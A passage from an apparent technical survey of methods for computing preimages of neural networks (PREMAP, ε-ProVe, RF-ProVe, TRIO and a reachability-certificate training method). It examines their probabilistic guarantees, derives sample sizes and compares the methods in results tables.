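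Zhang and colleagues are more cautious in the main text of the journal version than in the appendix. They write that tighter local bounds do not guarantee a global improvement in volume, and that splitting typically refines the polytope in each region. This doesn't strictly contradict Corollary 10 in the appendix, which allows the volume to stay the same as long as it never decreases. But "typically" is weaker than the proposition behind the corollary, which states that the two new polytopes always contain the old one. The first version included that proposition in the main text. The cautious wording is correct for the algorithm as printed.

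Quantitative verification remains sound despite this error, because it only requires that the final polytopes lie inside the preimage and that their volume is correct. But a run that ends at the iteration limit may return a smaller approximation than one it found earlier, so a program without the repairs above should save the largest approximation it has found.

### How many splits a target needs

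Even if no split lost volume, a user would not know how many splits were needed. With k unstable neurons, at most 2ᵏ − 1 neuron splits are needed to separate all activation patterns and obtain the exact preimage. For the 20 hidden neurons of the parking network, this limit is 1,048,575 splits. For the MNIST classifier with 600 hidden neurons, it could be as high as 2⁶⁰⁰ − 1, so the completeness result guarantees little about a run with 1,000 iterations.

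A much smaller bound on the number of splits is unlikely to hold for all networks, even for a low coverage target. To cover 1% of a preimage, PREMAP has to find at least one polytope inside it, which also shows that the preimage isn't empty. Deciding whether a preimage is empty is the NP-complete problem behind ordinary verification. If the number of splits grew only polynomially with network size, PREMAP would solve this problem quickly, leaving aside preimages with no volume.

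For input splits, we can sketch a bound on the uncovered volume for a particular network. The linear bounds get tighter as the region shrinks, so there is a constant c such that they are at most cs too low in a cube with side s. An uncovered point of the preimage must then have some gᵢ(x) between 0 and cs, which places it near the preimage's border. Suppose such points fill at most a share bcs of the box, where b is another constant. If the box has sides of length 1 and bc = 1, we need cubes with side 0.01 for this bound to guarantee that the uncovered points fill at most 1% of the box. This takes 10,000 cubes for two inputs and 10¹⁶ for eight.

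PREMAP needs far fewer regions in practice because it cuts only where a gap remains. On the largest Lunarlander box, which has eight inputs, 97 polytopes were enough for 75% coverage. But the constants b and c are hard to calculate for a real network, and Zhang and colleagues do not prove how many regions selective cutting saves. Users therefore have to run PREMAP to find out whether it reaches their target within the iteration limit.

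## Methods that state a probability for correctness or coverage

Some methods give up PREMAP's proof of correctness for speed. They propose regions, test each one on random points, and keep a region if every tested point has the required output. The regions may still contain some inputs that don't produce the required output, so their union may not be an inner approximation, but the methods provide a confidence level that such inputs are rare.

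### Purity and coverage

Call an input good if it belongs to the preimage. For a set B of regions, there are two separate questions:

- Purity is the share of B that is good, vol(B ∩ f_C⁻¹(O)) / vol(B).
- Coverage is the share of the preimage that B contains, vol(B ∩ f_C⁻¹(O)) / vol(f_C⁻¹(O)).

An inner approximation has a purity of 100%, so its coverage equals the coverage ratio used in the earlier sections. In the parking task, the whole square [0, 2]² covers 100% of the preimage for lot 1, but its purity is about 25%. A tiny square inside the preimage has a purity of 100% but covers almost none of it.

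The test for purity uses a result that the statistician S. S. Wilks published in 1942. Suppose less than a share r of a region is good. A random point is then good with probability below r, and n independent points are all good with probability below rⁿ. To limit the chance of wrongly accepting such a region to δ, we need

n ≥ ln δ / ln r

For a purity of 99.5% and a confidence of 99.9%, r is 0.995 and δ is 0.001, so n is 1,379. This number doesn't depend on the number of inputs or the size of the network. Up to 0.5% of the accepted region may still be bad.

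### Halving boxes until the samples agree

*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* introduced this approach to preimages with ε-ProVe. The method runs the network on n points drawn from a box, then keeps the box if all the points are good and discards it if all are bad. Otherwise it cuts the box in two and tests both parts, until the boxes reach a minimum size. It leaves out any box of that size that still contains both kinds of point.

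The confidence has to hold for all the accepted boxes together. For m boxes, the requirement becomes

n ≥ ln(1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m)) / ln r

With 10,000 boxes and the same r and δ as before, this is 3,216 points per box, and the experiments used 3,500. The proof counts only the boxes that ε-ProVe returns, but any box that ε-ProVe tests could pass by luck. The experiments allowed 18 successive cuts, so ε-ProVe could test up to 524,287 boxes. Accounting for all of them requires 4,006 points per box, which is a small correction.

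The coverage guarantee requires many more sample points. ε-ProVe can lose good inputs when it discards a box, because all n points may miss a small region of good inputs. With 3,500 points, it misses a region that fills 0.1% of the box about 3% of the time. To rule out such losses, the theorem requires 1 − r to be smaller than the volume of the smallest permitted box, relative to the whole input box. If each of the 18 cuts halves a box, that volume is 2⁻¹⁸ and even a single test would need about 1.8 million points, so the coverage theorem doesn't apply to the experiments as run.

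ε-ProVe still performed well in tests. On a small network with two inputs, it took 0.4 seconds to return 335 boxes that filled 78.5% of the input region. An exact count took 234 minutes and gave 79.1%. For another small network, an exact counter checked all 252 returned boxes and found bad inputs in only two, where they filled 0.03% and 0.05% of the volume.

### Candidate boxes from a random forest

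A single sequence of cuts can break the preimage into thousands of boxes. Marzari and colleagues wanted a shorter list, and in November 2025 they presented RF-ProVe (Random Forest Property Verifier). A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each trained on a different random selection of the data. Each tree cuts the input space into boxes by comparing one input at a time with a threshold. A forest normally combines the answers of its trees by majority vote, but RF-ProVe skips the vote and uses the boxes themselves. It works as follows:

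1. Draw 20,000 points from the input box and run the network to label each as good or bad.
2. Train the trees to separate good points from bad ones, with at most five cuts on the way to any box.
3. Take the next tree and collect the boxes that contain only good training points.
4. Draw n fresh points from each of these boxes and discard the box if any point is bad. Skip this test if the box already contains at least n training points.
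5. Add the remaining boxes to the result and remove any that lie entirely inside another.
6. Estimate the coverage from new points. Stop if it has reached the target, and otherwise return to step 3.

Boxes from different trees can overlap, so a later tree can cover a corner that an earlier one missed. RF-ProVe never refines a failed box and instead relies on other trees to produce a better one.

Step 4 uses fresh points because a tree is fitted to find boxes without bad training points, and a box with few training points can easily contain no bad ones by chance. This step reduced the bad share of the returned volume from 3.5% to 0.3% on Lunarlander and from 3.4% to 0.3% on Dubinsrejoin. The number of boxes also fell, from 190 to 42 on Lunarlander and from 308 to 136 on Dubinsrejoin. On Cartpole the bad share hardly changed, going from 0.39% to 0.3%, possibly because of the shortcut in step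 4. A box with 1,379 of the 20,000 training points fills about 7% of the input region, and a solution with few, large boxes may contain several that skipped the test.

The shortcut also weakens the purity guarantee, which requires points that had no influence on the choice of box. In addition, the printed formula gives 99.9% confidence only for each box separately. For 32,000 candidates, the largest number Marzari and colleagues consider, a joint confidence of 99.9% would require 3,448 points per box.

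The theorem can also fail when boxes overlap. According to the theorem, if every box is at least 99.5% pure, so is their union, but the proof adds up the volumes of the boxes as if they were disjoint. Suppose four boxes share a good core and each extends it by a thin bad strip on a different side. If the core has area 0.995 and each strip has area 0.005, every box is 99.5% pure. The union has area 1.015, of which 0.02, or about 2.0%, is bad. Testing fresh points drawn uniformly from the union would avoid this problem.

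### The sample size for coverage

The coverage theorem for RF-ProVe imagines a grid whose cells have side s, on an input box with sides of length 1. If enough training points fall in every cell, no good cell can go unnoticed. For d inputs, the required number of training points is

m > a·n / sᵈ

where a is a safety factor above 1. A cell contains a·n points on average, so it rarely contains fewer than n.

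Marzari and colleagues base the grid on the depth of the trees, setting s = 2⁻⁵ = 1/32 for five cuts. Cartpole has four inputs, so the grid has 1,048,576 cells. A factor of 1.2 is enough to make a shortage in any cell very unlikely. With that factor, the formula gives about 1.7 billion training points, but the experiments used 20,000.

The theorem also assumes that the preimage is a union of disjoint boxes, each at least k cells wide along every input, with k at least 3. This assumption rarely holds, because the preimage of a ReLU network usually has slanted borders. The theorem also requires the trees to cut only along grid lines and to keep cutting until every box is pure, which may take more than five cuts.

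If all the assumptions hold, the guaranteed coverage is

((k − 2)/k)ᵈ

because fitting a good box to the grid can lose up to one cell at each end along every input. With s = 1/32, k is at most 32. The guarantee is therefore at most 77% for four inputs and 60% for eight, however many points RF-ProVe draws. It could not have established the 90% target for Dubinsrejoin. In practice, RF-ProVe's coverage figure comes from a sample of 10,000 points, just like PREMAP's, and stopping at the first estimate that reaches the target biases it in the same way.

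### RF-ProVe against PREMAP

Marzari and colleagues ran all three methods on the same computer. The target coverage was 90% for VCAS and Dubinsrejoin and 75% for the other two tasks. They averaged the results for RF-ProVe over three runs.

| Task | Method | Regions | Coverage | Error | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 |
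| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 |
| Cartpole | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0% | 32.4 |
| Cartpole | ε-ProVe | 72 | 76.5% | 0.27% | 2.0 |
| Cartpole | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 |
| Lunarlander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85.4 |
| Lunarlander | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12.2 |
| Lunarlander | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 |
| Dubinsrejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 |
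| Dubinsrejoin | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 |
| Dubinsrejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 |

RF-ProVe's advantage is clearest on Dubinsrejoin, where it was the only method to reach the target and ε-ProVe ran out of memory. On Lunarlander, RF-ProVe was only about 1.4 times as fast as PREMAP, and ε-ProVe was faster than both. RF-ProVe's boxes may overlap, so its region counts aren't quite comparable with those of the other two.

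Sampling helps most where linear bounds are loose. RF-ProVe can accept a good region after 1,379 runs of the network, whereas PREMAP may have to split it many times first.

The measured errors of about 0.3% are within the permitted 0.5%, but they are higher than we would expect from the test alone. A box that is 0.3% bad passes a test with 1,379 fresh points only 1.6% of the time. Overlaps, the shortcut for well-filled boxes and the large number of candidates could all contribute to the higher errors.

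Marzari and colleagues also tested RF-ProVe on synthetic problems with up to 30 inputs. With a permitted error of 5%, coverage stayed above 75%. They left out image classifiers, arguing that regions of pixel values are hard to interpret and less useful for safety analysis.

A method can also propose regions from samples and verify them with linear bounds. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) divides the input space with regression trees and uses CROWN to check whether each region is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The proven regions give a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the network behaves safely. For example, if the safe regions have a total probability of 0.90 and the unsafe ones 0.04, this probability lies between 0.90 and 0.96. The algorithm keeps dividing the undecided regions until the gap between the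 bounds is small enough.

### Finding failures while training a safety certificate

Approximate regions can be useful without a guarantee of purity if a later step checks every input taken from them. Clement and colleagues use them this way in October 2026 work on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that calculates the states from which a system can stay safe indefinitely.

They train a network V to output zero or less at these states. For V to be a valid certificate, every state x with V(x) ≤ 0 must be safe, and V must also be zero or less at the state that follows x. The states that break either condition form a preimage, and the certificate is valid exactly when this preimage is empty.

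An earlier training method searched for violations with gradient steps, which find isolated states and can miss failures elsewhere. Clement and colleagues instead use a forest like RF-ProVe's to enumerate regions of violating states, with coverage set to 95% in their toy example. The program draws states from these regions, checks each one against the two conditions, and trains V on the confirmed violations. Because of this check, non-violating states in a region only waste samples, but missing a region can leave failures uncorrected.

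When the search stops finding violations, an exact solver checks both conditions over the whole state space. The certificate's guarantee comes from this final proof and doesn't depend on the 95%.

The table compares the two training methods, with results averaged over three runs. "Safe states found" is the share of truly safe states that the certificate includes, estimated from 100,000 random states.

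| Task | Safe states found, gradient search | Safe states found, enumeration | Seconds, gradient search | Seconds, enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 | 108 |
| Unicycle | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 | 1,287 |
| Model racing car | no certificate | 61.6% | over 9,000 | 1,729 |
| Cart Pole | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 | 1,970 |
| Robot arm | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 | 1,732 |

The gain is mainly in speed, although times varied widely between runs. Only the robot arm's certificate became much larger. The Cart Pole certificate became slightly smaller, which Clement and colleagues attribute to curved borders that boxes fit poorly.

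A further experiment replaced the enumeration with uniform random sampling to test whether the regions themselves helped. On the pendulum, training took 1,934 iterations with random sampling and 1,563 with enumeration. On the robot arm, random sampling produced no certificate in 5,000 iterations, while enumeration produced one in 2,129.

The proof applies to a network that models the system under a backup controller, so it holds for the real system only if this model is accurate. In five simulated races, a safety filter based on the certificate prevented all collisions, while the ordinary controller crashed every time and the backup controller crashed four times. The filter also braked when the predicted state lay outside the certified region, so the certificate may not be the only reason it prevented collisions.

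### Networks designed for exact preimages

The model that Hess and Feuerriegel proposed in September 2026, whose preimages are unions of ellipsoids, is called TRIO. It has one output and the form

F(x) = min over r = 1, …, Q of [ βᵣ + φᵣ(dᵣ(x)) ]

Here dᵣ(x) is a stretched distance from a learned centre cᵣ, given by dᵣ(x)² = (x − cᵣ)ᵀAᵣ(x − cᵣ), where the matrix Aᵣ sets the stretching. The function φᵣ can be complicated, even a neural network, as long as it starts at zero and always increases.

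A term with βᵣ > t contributes no ellipsoid to the preimage F(x) ≤ t. Any other term contributes one with centre cᵣ and radius φᵣ⁻¹(t − βᵣ), measured in its stretched distance. For example, let

F(x) = min( (x + 1)², 0.5 + (x − 1)² )

For t = 1, the radii are 1 and √0.5, and the preimage is the union of [−2, 0] and [0.29, 1.71]. For t = 0.25, the second term contributes no points, so the preimage is [−1.5, −0.5]. The same trained model gives the exact preimage for every threshold.

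Optimising over the preimage also becomes easy. The minimum of a linear function on an ellipsoid has a closed form, so we can calculate it for each ellipsoid and take the smallest. With an ordinary network, the same task requires searching through nonlinear constraints.

Every set of the form F(x) ≤ t must be a union of ellipsoids. The condition F(x) ≥ t gives the space outside these ellipsoids, which is harder to handle. A classifier with several output conditions would need a different construction.

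In principle, TRIO can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region as closely as desired. But with Q terms and d inputs, the guaranteed error shrinks only in proportion to Q^(−1/d), so halving it takes four times as many terms with two inputs and 256 times as many with eight.

TRIO lost little accuracy in the tests, though none had more than five inputs. One set of tests used a family of oscillating functions with two inputs. On the simplest of these, TRIO's typical error was 0.0019, compared with 0.0017 for a smooth network of similar size and 0.0068 for a ReLU network. On the function that oscillated most, TRIO was the most accurate of the three.

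Another test used a model of an electricity grid's safety limits to find the largest safe supply of renewable power. TRIO's answer averaged 109.5 megawatts and took 7 milliseconds. A smooth network with a local solver took 220 milliseconds and found 112.0 megawatts, which also passed the grid simulator's safety check. TRIO had found the true optimum of its own model, but that model slightly underestimated how much power was safe.

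Hess and Feuerriegel also compared TRIO with PREMAP2 on a standard test function with two inputs. PREMAP2 covered 80% of a ReLU network's preimage in 228 seconds, and doubling its budget from 1,024 to 2,048 brought no visible improvement. TRIO computed the complete preimage of its own model in 0.01 seconds. The two preimages are of different models, and the times exclude training.

TRIO's preimage is "exact" only for the trained model. Its overlap with the test function's preimage, measured as intersection divided by union, was 96%. If we know that F is within e of the true function everywhere, the set F(x) ≤ t − e is an inner approximation of the true preimage. An average error on test data doesn't provide such a bound. If TRIO itself is the deployed model, this correction is unnecessary.

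### Proofs, estimates and shapes

| Approach | What it proves | What it estimates | Shape of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP | Every point in the set is good | Coverage, and usually volume | Disjoint polytopes |
| ε-ProVe | Nothing about individual points | Purity of each box, with a stated confidence | Disjoint boxes |
| RF-ProVe | Nothing about individual points | Purity of each box, with a stated confidence, and coverage | Boxes that may overlap |
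| Regression trees with CROWN | Each accepted region is entirely safe or entirely unsafe | Where to divide the input space | Regions that share at most a border |
| Enumeration-guided training | The final certificate is valid for the modelled system | Where the certificate fails during training | Boxes during training, then the region V(x) ≤ 0 |
| TRIO | The preimage of the trained model is complete and exact | How well the model matches the true function | Ellipsoids that may overlap |
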